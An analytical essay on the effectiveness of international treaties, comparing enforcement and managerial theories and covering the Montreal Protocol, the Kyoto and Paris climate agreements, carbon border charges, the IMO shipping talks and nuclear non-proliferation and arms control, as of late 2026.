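| What the team compared | What it found | Another possible explanation |
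|---|---|---|
| Six policy fields | Only trade and finance treaties consistently had the intended effects | Countries that already want to trade more may be the ones that join |
| Enforcement mechanisms | Outside trade and finance, the only design choice that went with better results | Governments that mean to comply may accept penalties more readily |
| Complaint, oversight and transparency mechanisms | No link with better results | States may add these where they most expect cheating |
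| Size of the negotiating forum | Smaller forums seemed to do better | Small groups may agree with each other before they start |
| When the study measured the effect | Largest at signing, much smaller at ratification, none at entry into force | Governments may sign once they have already decided to change |

Trade and finance treaties did well with or without enforcement mechanisms. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which preceded the World Trade Organization, was associated with less child labour, while the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour and worse human rights practices. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them. But every UN member except the United States has joined this convention, so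 researchers have almost no non-members to compare with its members.

Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort if they lack enforcement mechanisms. Their evidence does not support so strong a conclusion. They acknowledge that many treaties in the other five fields may have had too little rigorous study, and failing to detect an effect does not show that there is none. Their method is also poorly suited to treaties meant to prevent catastrophes, because if a treaty helped prevent a nuclear war, that war would not appear in the data.

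The team's published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, listed enforcement among the comparisons to be made, so the finding on enforcement is unlikely to be a pattern the team noticed by chance and explained afterwards. However, the plan counted "naming and shaming" as enforcement, whereas the definition Poirier gives covers only sanctions by a legal authority.

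### Why it is hard to tell what a treaty caused

If the members of a pollution treaty pollute less than other countries, the treaty may have made them cleaner, or clean countries may have been more willing to join. The second explanation is a selection effect, which occurs when the countries that join differ from the others in ways that also influence the result.

Governments may also choose a treaty's clauses based on how hard the problem is. For example, they might leave penalties out of a treaty on a pollutant that industry is already abandoning, but include them in a treaty on one that industry wants to keep using.

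| | Easy problem, no penalties | Hard problem, with penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Change in emissions without a treaty | −30% | +10% |
| Change in emissions with the treaty | −32% | −5% |
| Effect of the treaty | 2 points | 15 points |

Someone who saw only the middle row would think that the treaty without penalties had worked better. Penalties can also look more effective than they are, if governments accept them only for things they were going to do anyway. The link between enforcement and results in Hoffman's synthesis could therefore understate or overstate what penalties achieve.

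Researchers have tried to account for how hard each treaty's problem is to solve. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements*, a review of twenty years of research, describes a scale that runs from "benign" problems, on which countries want the same thing, to "malign" ones, on which their interests conflict. Salt pollution in a shared river is malign, because the countries upstream cause it and those downstream suffer. The review also notes that scholars disagree about what makes a treaty effective. Some judge a treaty by whether it solved the problem and others by the rules it produced or the behaviour it changed, so it can succeed by one measure and fail by another.

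The greatest difficulty is that nobody can observe what the same countries would have done without the treaty, which is the first row of the table. Researchers can try to estimate it from earlier trends. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* used forecasts of cigarette consumption to separate the effect of adopting the treaty from the effects of the policies it recommends. Such comparisons assume that nothing else important changed at the same time.

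*Experimentally Testing the Effectiveness of Human Rights Treaties* reviews a small body of experimental work. Experimenters can test whether people object more to a policy after learning that it breaks a treaty, but they can't assign treaties to countries at random.

*The latent net effectiveness of institutional complexes*, a later paper, models what environmental treaties could achieve if states fully carried them out, using features such as membership, budget and enforcement. The model takes its estimates of how much each feature helps from earlier research, so it can't be used to check whether the features work.

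### Full compliance with an easy promise

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze the number of launchers each had for intercontinental ballistic missiles. The United States was building no new ones, and the agreement let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. Both could also add missiles on submarines and improve the weapons they had. The United States could comply fully with the freeze on launchers by doing what it already planned.

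Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, use this agreement to show why a high compliance rate can mislead. They compare states to an orchestra that rarely plays a wrong note because it chooses easy pieces. A freeze may still have some value, since it can prevent a build-up that neither side has yet begun, but we can't tell from the compliance record whether it prevented one.

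### Help or punishment?

Chayes and Chayes, whose approach Downs and colleagues call the managerial school, think that states seldom break treaties deliberately to gain an advantage. They attribute most breaches to ambiguous text, a government's lack of capacity to comply, or social and economic changes that it can't control. They recommend better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and more transparency. They distrust sanctions, partly because only major powers can impose them alone.

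Downs and colleagues accept that states usually comply with treaties and that treaties rarely rely on enforcement, but they doubt that this would continue if treaties required more. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and can agree to lower them. As the agreed cut deepens, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. A threat to suspend cooperation for two periods is enough to deter cheating on a cut of 5 percent. A cut of about 37 percent requires a threat to suspend cooperation forever, and no threat of suspension can deter cheating on a deeper cut.

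| Question | Chayes and Chayes expect | Downs and colleagues expect |
|---|---|---|
| Where do breaches occur? | Where the text is vague or the government lacks capacity | Where cheating pays |
| What prevents them? | Clarification, help and transparency | A penalty that costs the cheat more than it gains |
| What happens as treaties become more demanding? | Good management can still secure compliance | Enforcement has to become stronger too |

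The history of trade agreements supports Downs and colleagues. Under GATT, either side in a dispute could block a ruling, and members used sanctions only once. When members agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also strengthened enforcement. Under the new rules, members could block a ruling or the winner's retaliation only if they all agreed to do so. The European Union similarly gave its court more power as its members integrated further. But strong enforcement can weaken. From 2019 the United States kept the World Trade Organization's appeals body short of the judges it needed, so a state that lost a case could stall the ruling by appealing.

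Evidence from arms control is more mixed. The Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of fleets after the First World War, left terms such as "naval base" undefined. This caused some of the disputes over compliance, as Chayes and Chayes would expect. But Japan and Italy each built a cruiser 20 percent larger than announced, which is hard to explain by vague wording or a lack of capacity. The United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics held it back from responding to those it knew about or suspected, so more transparency would have helped only if it had led to a response.

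The treaties that ended the Cold War arms race are harder for Downs and colleagues to explain. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate intermediate-range missiles and then to cut strategic warheads by about 40 percent, without formal penalties. Downs and colleagues reply that these cuts only seem deep because we compare them with the plans of a Soviet system that was about to disappear. That explains the strategic cuts, agreed in 1991, better than it explains the missile treaty, signed four years before the Soviet Union broke up.

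On balance, the evidence favours Downs and colleagues where a state can gain a lot by cheating. In Hoffman's synthesis, enforcement was associated with better results and transparency was not, which also supports their view, though selection effects weaken that evidence. Chayes and Chayes are more convincing where a government wants to comply but can't. For example, punishing a poor country for failing to report an outbreak would do little good if it has no laboratory that can identify the disease.

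Enforcement can come from outside the treaty. Downs and colleagues think the most effective kind may be decentralised, as when a state links one agreement to another or retaliates alone. Trade treaties may have done well in Hoffman's synthesis, even without formal penalties, because a country can usually raise its own tariffs against a country that cheats.

### What states write into their agreements

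In *The Continent of International Law* (2016), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos argues that states practise "rational design", meaning that they choose clauses to fit the problem they face. Scholars tend to study famous agreements, so she used a random sample of 234 from the United Nations' treaty register to learn how states design agreements in general. The sample includes 103 agreements on economics, 43 on the environment, 41 on human rights and 47 on security, and many are between only two countries.

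Koremenos reports figures on punishment and assistance in *What’s Left Out and Why?* (2012), on monitoring in *Monitoring provisions* (2016), and on escape clauses in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (2016). An escape clause lets a state set aside a duty in special circumstances without leaving the agreement.

| Clause | Share of all agreements | How it varies |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 60% | 89% of disarmament agreements, but no monetary ones |
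| Dispute settlement | About 50% | About twice as common in human rights agreements as in environmental ones |
| Formal punishment | 33% | 46% in economics, 44% in human rights, 17% in security, 9% in the environment |
| Escape clause | 19% | Only about 6% of agreements have no escape clause, withdrawal clause or time limit |
| Help with complying | 3% | 7% in the environment, 1 to 2% elsewhere |

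It is surprising that so few treaties provide for help if Chayes and Chayes are right that many breaches happen because states lack the capacity to comply. Koremenos suggests that states may doubt that help works, or may arrange it informally.

Her theory links clauses to particular problems.

| Problem | Clause that fits | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each state gains by cheating | Punishment, and a third party to settle disputes | Makes cheating less profitable |
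| A later government may want to break the promise | Punishment | Offsets the political pressure at home |
| States can't tell what others are doing | Monitoring | Shows who is complying |
| States don't know how the agreement will turn out | A time limit, an escape clause or a right to leave | Makes it less risky to join |
| States need a common technical standard | No punishment | Nobody gains by departing from an agreed standard |

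To test this, one set of coders judged which problems each agreement addressed, and another recorded its clauses, so that neither judgement influenced the other. In her opening chapter, *(Re)discovering the continent*, Koremenos says agreements that need a punishment clause to keep cooperation stable usually have one. She also argues that if each state gains by cheating and the agreement lacks suitable clauses, states will not comply and often will not even ratify.

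The sample supports the first of these claims much better than the second. It shows what states thought an agreement needed, but they could have been wrong. It contains only agreements that took effect, so it leaves out negotiations that collapsed because no one would accept penalties. A two-page agreement on fighting locusts also counts the same as a treaty on nuclear weapons.

Only about one in six security agreements has a formal punishment clause, even though cheating on them can be extremely dangerous. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has none, although Koremenos's theory predicts that it should. She argues that states sometimes leave punishment out deliberately, with an implicit understanding that violators may still be punished. This gives states flexibility and makes it easier for very different countries to join.

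A missing clause looks the same whether states had such an understanding or just couldn't agree on a penalty. Koremenos therefore uses her statistical model to identify agreements that ought to have a punishment clause but don't, and proposes detailed case studies to find out why. The later history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly supports her explanation. The Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea over its nuclear programme even though the treaty prescribed no penalty, but the sanctions didn't stop North Korea from building more weapons.

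## Why did the ozone agreement succeed where the climate agreements fell short?

The Montreal Protocol, unlike the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, includes a written penalty for states that stay outside it. It also pays poorer members to comply, and those members have stopped making and using nearly all of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Neither of the main climate agreements, the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement, has come close to a similar cut in greenhouse gas emissions. But ozone was an easier problem, so the comparison alone doesn't show that the Montreal Protocol was better designed.

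### How the ozone agreement works

Governments started with the Vienna Convention of 1985. It is a framework convention, a treaty that sets aims and institutions and leaves detailed duties to later protocols. It committed members to share research but did not require them to cut ozone-depleting chemicals. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, industrial countries agreed that by the end of the 1990s they would halve their use of five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals found in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The limits cover both production and consumption, which is defined as production plus imports minus exports. Officials can therefore calculate consumption from factory and customs records, without inspecting the products that contain CFCs.

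Members soon tightened the treaty, agreeing in 1990 to end the use of CFCs by 2000. In 1992 industrial countries moved the date forward to 1996. The treaty now covers nearly a hundred ozone-depleting chemicals.

Members could speed up the cuts so quickly because the Protocol lets them tighten the schedule for a chemical it already covers without ratifying the change. Such a change, called an adjustment, needs a two-thirds majority that includes most of the richer members and most of the poorer ones, and it binds every member about six months later. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which applies only to the countries that ratify it. Panels of scientists, economists and engineers report at least every four years on the state of the ozone layer and on where industry can now do without the chemicals.

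Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person got ten more years to meet the original limits. In 1990, members also created the Multilateral Fund to pay these countries' extra costs. If a refrigerator factory has to spend $2 million on new equipment to stop using CFCs, the Fund can cover it, so the owner loses nothing by complying. China and India stayed out of the treaty until members had agreed to create the Fund. Rich countries have since paid in well over $4 billion. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that supports the treaty, members agreed in November 2026 on $695 million for the next three years, of which $360 million is new money.

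Countries that stay out of the Montreal Protocol lose trade. Members may not trade the controlled chemicals with outsiders, or import products such as refrigerators that contain them, unless the outsider can show that it follows the rules. In the earlier example of ten countries, acting alone left a country 2.5 worse off. Suppose each member's trade limits leave an outsider 0.5 worse off. With six members, an outsider loses 3 and does better to join, but with four it loses only 2 and stays out. Trade limits therefore work best if many countries join at the start, and the Protocol took effect only after countries responsible for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it.

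Members have also combined help with penalties when a country broke the rules. When Russia said in 1995 that it would miss the deadline for ending CFC production, the other members arranged funding to close its factories and restricted its exports of the chemicals until it complied. Russia stopped production in 2000.

### Extending the treaty to a greenhouse gas

Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In the 2016 Kigali Amendment, members agreed to cut HFCs too. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) gives the schedule.

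| Countries | Limits begin | Final cut |
|---|---|---|
| Richer countries | 2019 | 85% by 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China | 2024 | 80% by 2045 |
| India, the Gulf states and a few others | 2028 | 85% by 2047 |

By October 2026, 175 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the next year. The Secretariat expects the cuts to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

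### How well it has worked

Members have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, by the Secretariat's count. The chemicals already in the air take decades to break down. WMO reports that their level in the Antarctic stratosphere has still fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to the level before the ozone hole. Unusual weather made the 2026 ozone hole the seventh-largest in 48 years, but NOAA quotes a scientist's estimate that it could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the chemicals had still been at their peak.

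The projection that Antarctic ozone will recover by about 2066 dates from 2022. The full report of the next assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of the year. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), recovery could come up to a decade later than expected, partly because of leaks of chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products, a use the Protocol exempts. Scientists also measure more HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, in the atmosphere than countries' reports explain. In November 2026 members asked for more research on the gap but couldn't agree on new monitoring stations or on stronger measures against illegal trade.

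### Kyoto and Paris

The Kyoto Protocol set no emissions targets for developing countries, including China, which became the largest emitter within a decade. The United States Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any such arrangement months before governments adopted the treaty, so American ratification was never likely.

The Kyoto Protocol's penalty was weak because each country had to agree to its own next target. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30 percent, so emitting 10 million tonnes too much would mean 13 million tonnes of extra cuts. But the country could ask for a next target that was 13 million tonnes looser, or refuse to take one. Canada left before any penalty could apply, and Japan and Russia took no targets for the second period, which ran from 2013 to 2020. The amendment that set the second-period targets did not take effect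 until 31 December 2020, the day they expired.

The countries that stayed in the agreement for the whole first period met their targets, though some bought credits for cuts made elsewhere. Russia and its neighbours needed little effort because their emissions had collapsed along with Soviet industry. But the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about half between 1990 and 2012.

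The goal of the 2015 Paris Agreement is to keep warming well below 2°C, and preferably to 1.5°C. Every country is expected to make a pledge but decides for itself what to promise. Governments submit new pledges every five years, report on their progress every two, and review progress together in the global stocktake before each new round. A committee looks into failures to report, but it can't punish anyone.

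By 9 November 2026, 163 members had submitted pledges for the latest round, but the pledges are too small. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) estimates global warming by 2100 under different assumptions.

| If governments… | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Continue current policies | 2.7°C |
| Meet their 2030 and 2035 targets | 2.6°C |
| Also meet their binding long-term targets | 2.1°C |
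| Meet every target they have announced | 1.9°C |

In October 2026, the United Nations Environment Programme estimated that emissions must fall by 45 percent between 2025 and 2035 to hold peak warming to about 1.7 or 1.8°C and then bring it back to 1.5°C (*UN Emissions Gap Report*, 2026, reprinted on the blog Desdemona Despair). The new pledges would cut emissions by 11 to 15 percent.

Supporters of the Paris Agreement can point to some progress. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft for the November 2026 climate talks, contrasts the 2.6°C of warming expected under current pledges with the more than 4°C in some projections before Paris. Some of that improvement would have happened anyway, because solar and wind power have spread faster than even optimistic forecasters expected. But climate policy may have helped make solar panels cheap, so it's hard to say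 how much credit Paris deserves. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that countries at the November talks failed to agree on a pact.

The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026. That month President Trump also ordered its withdrawal from the 1992 climate convention. Leaving the convention takes a year from formal notice, so the United States was still a party in early December 2026.

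### Why the results differed

One explanation is that the United States had far more to gain from protecting the ozone layer than from the Kyoto climate agreement. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared forecasts from the time, using American government figures for ozone and figures from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer for Kyoto.

| Policy | Benefit to the United States | Cost to the United States |
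|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, with other countries | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |
| The same cuts by the United States alone | $1,363 billion | $21 billion |
| Kyoto Protocol | $12 billion | $325 billion |

Most of the benefit of protecting the ozone layer came from preventing deaths from skin cancer over more than a century. Even acting alone, the United States would have gained about 65 times what it spent. These numbers support Barrett's view that industrial countries had reason to act on ozone without a treaty. The Kyoto estimate now looks low because economists have since greatly raised their estimates of climate damage. In 2023 the American government put the worldwide damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at about $190. But if Americans bore a tenth of that, the United States acting alone would gain only from cuts that cost less than $19 a tonne.

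Clearer science explains less of the ozone agreement's success than other factors do. Governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol weeks before scientists announced the measurements that tied the Antarctic ozone hole to CFCs. Better evidence probably helped persuade them to move from halving CFCs to banning them. But the evidence on climate change is now very strong too, and governments still haven't promised large enough emissions cuts.

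Another explanation is that CFCs were easy to replace and few companies made them. The American company DuPont supplied about a quarter of the world's CFCs and could expect to sell the replacements as well, whereas most coal companies don't make solar panels. However, the substitutes were partly a result of the agreement. In 1987, industry had no ready substitute for many uses of CFCs, and companies developed them faster once the treaty guaranteed a market.

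HFCs allow a better test of these explanations because they damage the climate, not the ozone layer. No country gains from cutting HFCs on its own the way the United States gained from cutting CFCs, yet most have agreed to cut them. The Secretariat says the Montreal model suited HFCs because substitutes existed for many uses, so members could limit production directly. American manufacturers of the substitutes also supported the Kigali Amendment, and the Senate approved it in 2022 by 69 votes to 27. Large national gains therefore don't seem essential if substitutes are available and a working treaty already exists.

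The phase-out of leaded petrol suggests that a treaty is not always essential either. In 2021, Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, after a United Nations campaign without a binding agreement. Refiners had affordable alternatives, and lead mostly harmed people near the traffic, so each government had its own reason to act. Still, the phase-out might have finished decades sooner with deadlines and a fund.

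Substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals seem to have mattered most, and the treaty's design seems to have helped create them and spread them to countries that would otherwise have waited to adopt them. This judgement is based on a handful of cases, most of which involved several causes at once.

### What a designer could copy

Negotiators cannot recreate the health benefits, such as preventing skin cancer, that made the ozone treaty worthwhile, but they can choose where to start. A treaty on one gas or industry with few producers is easier to write and enforce than one on all emissions, and governments can pay for research into substitutes where no good one exists yet. Charles Sabel and David Victor argue in *Fixing the Climate* (2022) that the ozone panels worked because engineers from industry examined one use at a time and the treaty's members allowed exemptions where no alternative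 existed, as with asthma inhalers. Companies had a reason to reveal what was possible because they expected a ban anyway.

Adjustments, delayed obligations and expert panels are also easy to copy. They let governments start with modest commitments and tighten them later, but only if the members still want to.

The ozone agreement's funding would be hard to reproduce at the scale climate action requires. Its Multilateral Fund could cover nearly all of poorer countries' costs because replacing CFCs was cheap. The Fund's latest budget is about $230 million a year. Rich countries promised poorer ones $100 billion a year for climate action, over 400 times as much, and even that covers only part of the cost.

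Trade limits cost the countries that impose them little, and members of the ozone agreement had a further reason to use them. If members had bought CFC refrigerators from non-members, factories could have moved abroad. Refusing these imports protected members' own industries as well as the ozone layer, which made the threat to restrict trade believable. Similar limits for climate would have to cover nearly all goods, because nearly all take fossil fuel to make.

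### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus proposed a simpler penalty in *Climate Clubs* (2015). A club is a group of states that gives benefits to its members and excludes or penalises outsiders. Members of his club would keep their domestic carbon price at or above an agreed minimum and put the same tariff on all imports from non-members, however much carbon was emitted to make the goods. The tariff is meant only to get countries to join.

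He tested this in a model with fifteen regions. Without a tariff, no effective club survived. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of about 2 percent was enough to bring in every region. At $50, it took a tariff of around 5 percent, and at $100, even a 10 percent tariff fell well short of full participation.

A simple calculation shows why the tariff has to rise so fast. Suppose a country exports $100 billion of goods to the club, and its exporters bear half of any tariff. A carbon price of $25 a tonne would lead it to cut emissions by 50 million tonnes, and each further $25 would add another 50 million. The cost of these cuts ranges from almost nothing for the cheapest tonne to the full carbon price for the last, so the average tonne costs half the carbon price.

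| Carbon price | Tonnes cut | Cost of joining | Tariff with the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 50 million | $0.6 billion | 1.25% |
| $50 | 100 million | $2.5 billion | 5% |
| $100 | 200 million | $10 billion | 20% |

Doubling the carbon price doubles both the amount a country cuts its emissions and the average cost of those cuts. The total cost quadruples, so the incentive to join must be four times as large. A climate club can therefore enforce a moderate policy much more easily than an ambitious one.

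The model also assumes that outsiders don't retaliate, but a large economy probably would. A tariff on all its goods would also break World Trade Organization rules unless members changed them or found an exception. Nordhaus accepts that governments would need to amend trade law. Poor countries also have a complaint, since they did little to cause climate change and would have to choose between an expensive carbon price and a tariff. The club could return money to them, but that would make membership more expensive for rich countries.

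Who starts a climate club also matters, because one with a small market can't do much harm to outsiders. The United States is unlikely to join one soon. The G7, a group of rich democracies, set up a body called the Climate Club in 2022, but it has no common carbon price or tariff.

### Trade pressure in practice

The nearest thing to Nordhaus's penalty is the European Union's carbon border charge, which began to apply in January 2026. It covers imports of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. European producers of these goods must hold permits for their emissions, and the charge is meant to make importers pay a similar price. If making a tonne of steel released two tonnes of carbon dioxide and the permit price was €75, the full charge would be €150, less any carbon price already paid abroad. Importers pay only a small part of this at first, because European producers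 still get most of their permits free. The charge applies in full from 2034.

That deduction gives other governments a reason to price carbon themselves, since they can then keep money that would otherwise go to Europe. Turkey, which sells a lot of steel and cement to the EU, passed a law in 2025 creating its own carbon market. But the charge puts far less pressure on countries than a club tariff would. A steelmaker can send its cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere without cutting its total emissions. Russia has challenged the charge at the World Trade Organization, and in 2025 the EU promised the United States that it would consider more flexible treatment for American companies. The countries most likely to respond by pricing carbon are those that depend on the European market and can't easily threaten it in return.

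In the dispute over shipping, a large economy used trade pressure to stop a climate measure. Ships produce around 3 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. In April 2025, members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency, voted 63 to 16 to approve a draft that would limit emissions per unit of fuel energy and charge ships that exceeded the limit.

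The United States then threatened tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions against countries that supported it. When members met in October 2025 to adopt the rules, they voted 57 to 49 to wait a year. Nobody can show how many votes the threats changed, because some governments were also worried about cost. *Who Gets to Tax the Seas?* (Zaritsky and Patrick, 2026) treats the dispute as a test of whether international bodies can defy the United States.

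The second attempt ended on 4 December 2026, again without a vote on adoption. Most countries still backed the basic design, according to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). The United States, Saudi Arabia and several others opposed any compulsory carbon price, as Gao (2026) reports in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*. Instead of voting on adoption, members approved the outline of a new text, which Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes as weaker. Negotiations on it continue in April 2027, and the rules would take effect in 2029, two years later than planned. Arsenio Dominguez, the head of the IMO, defended the decision not to force a vote, arguing that a divided membership would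 have struggled to write the detailed rules and carry them out.

The shipping rules had two of the ozone treaty's strengths. Once members adopt such a measure, it takes effect without each of them ratifying it, unless enough of them object. Ports can also apply it to any ship that calls, so an owner gains little by registering in a country that stays out. Neither feature helped, because the rules were never adopted. Clean fuel for ships is also still expensive, whereas substitutes for CFCs soon became cheap. In 1987 the United States was pressing other countries to accept an ozone treaty, and its large market gave weight to the threat of trade limits. It later used that market to threaten supporters of the shipping rules.

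## What do agreements on weapons and disease show about controlling dangerous technology?

Some governments have wanted nuclear weapons badly enough to lie about them for years, whereas no government wants carbon dioxide for its own sake. States can't ban everything that goes into nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, because uranium also fuels power stations, and many dangerous chemicals and microbes have uses in industry and medicine. Officials call technology with both peaceful and military uses "dual-use".

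*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examined security agreements of this kind for lessons about AI. It compared the powers each agreement created, who governed it and what happened when a member broke the rules. The table covers three of the paper's cases and adds the newest agreement on disease.

| Agreement | What states exchange | What inspectors check | Who decides on a breach |
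|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Most members give up nuclear weapons in return for civilian technology and a promise of disarmament | Nuclear material, mainly at sites the state has declared | The nuclear agency's board, then the UN Security Council |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | All members give up the weapons, and get help with peaceful chemistry | Weapons stocks and chemical plants | The members by vote, then the Security Council |
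| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All members give up the weapons | Nothing | The Security Council, if a member complains |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | Samples of dangerous pathogens in return for vaccines and medicines | Not settled | Not settled |

### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other member promised not to acquire any. In return, members promised to share civilian nuclear technology, and the five agreed to negotiate towards disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons.

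Many states without nuclear weapons accepted this seemingly poor deal mainly to be sure that their neighbours had none either, and for that they needed someone to check. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, does this. A state declares how much nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors compare its records with their own measurements.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships out 7,900 kg. It should have 600 kg left. But if the plant can measure what passes through it only to within 1 percent, a gap of 80 kg could be measurement error, and 80 kg is enough for several bombs. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras and seals. Their job is much easier at an ordinary power station, where they can count the fuel assemblies.

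The agency cannot punish anyone, but its 35-member board can report a state to the Security Council if it finds that the state has broken its obligations. Thirteen of the board's seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology.

### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Iraq passed its inspections throughout the 1980s. After it lost the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors with much wider powers found a large secret weapons programme, part of it at a site the agency had been visiting regularly. The earlier inspectors had checked the material Iraq declared and hardly looked for anything else.

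The agency then began to use satellite images, other governments' intelligence and dust samples, which can reveal traces of nuclear work. In 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement under which a state declares far more, including its uranium mines and any factories that make enrichment equipment. Inspectors can also visit more places, often with 24 hours' notice. But each state chooses whether to accept the Protocol. About 140 have, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

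Inspectors did better in North Korea, where their samples suggested in 1992 that the country had made more plutonium than it had declared. When they asked to see two more sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of new reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments had more than a decade's warning, but a military strike risked a war that could have devastated Seoul, and China was unwilling to put enough pressure on North Korea to bring down its government.

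Iran's case shows a different weakness. Sanctions give a state a reason to comply only if it expects compliance to end them. An exile group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, inspectors confirmed that Iran had violated its obligations, and the Security Council imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran agreed to strict limits and extensive inspections in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although, as Wasil and colleagues note, the IAEA had found that Iran was complying. Iran then gradually abandoned the limits, and the United States and Israel later bombed nuclear sites that were under inspection.

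States can also disregard inspections that find no violation. In March 2003 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq, but the United States invaded that month.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's overall record is still better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. It is unclear how much of this is due to the treaty, since countries such as Japan and West Germany also had American protection and might not have built nuclear weapons even without the treaty.

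### Limits on the largest arsenals

The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not limit how many nuclear weapons the states allowed to keep them can have. The United States and Russia set limits for themselves through a series of agreements with each other. One of these, New START, took effect in 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, meaning those ready for use on long-range missiles and bombers.

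Each side checked the other's compliance with the START treaties. Under the original treaty, inspectors stayed at certain missile plants around the clock and could examine any vehicle big enough to carry a missile. New START relied on periodic visits, data exchanges and monitoring by satellites, which each side promised not to obstruct. A joint commission handled disputes, and both sides had to agree on any decision.

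These checks worked for about a decade. Inspections paused during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would keep to the limits, but they could no longer confirm each other's compliance.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. President Putin had offered to keep observing its main limits for another year, but the United States never formally replied (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Russia says it will stay within those limits as long as the United States does. The United States wants a new treaty that also covers Russia's shorter-range weapons and deals with China's growing arsenal. China said in February that it would not join disarmament talks at this stage because the United States and Russia should cut their larger arsenals first.

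A third large arsenal makes equal limits harder to agree on. Suppose the United States wants at least as many warheads as Russia and China combined, while Russia wants at least as many as the United States. If Russia matches the United States, any Chinese warheads push the combined total above the American one. So unless China has none, at least one of the other two would have to accept less than it wants, however much the three trusted each other.

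Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty meet about every five years to review it, and in May 2026 they failed for the third time running to agree on a final document. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never have nuclear weapons, and Iran refused to accept it. Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese diplomat who chaired the meeting, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, argues that review conferences should not focus on regional issues, because all three deadlocked over a regional issue. The damage is probably less than Viet feared, because inspections continue whether or not the members agree on a document. But the consensus rule lets any member block a statement that nearly all the others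 support.

On 19 November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and issued a declaration, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Only the last of its four points concerns nuclear weapons. The presidents repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and said their countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. Putin said the statement would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

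Reagan and Gorbachev declared in 1985 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought," and two years later they agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles. Five nuclear powers, including Russia, repeated the sentence in January 2022, weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. The sentence alone is therefore a poor guide to what states will do next. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that President Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate, which might be a real opening. However, President Trump said the same morning that China had asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons, which sounds like the old demand.

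### Chemical weapons

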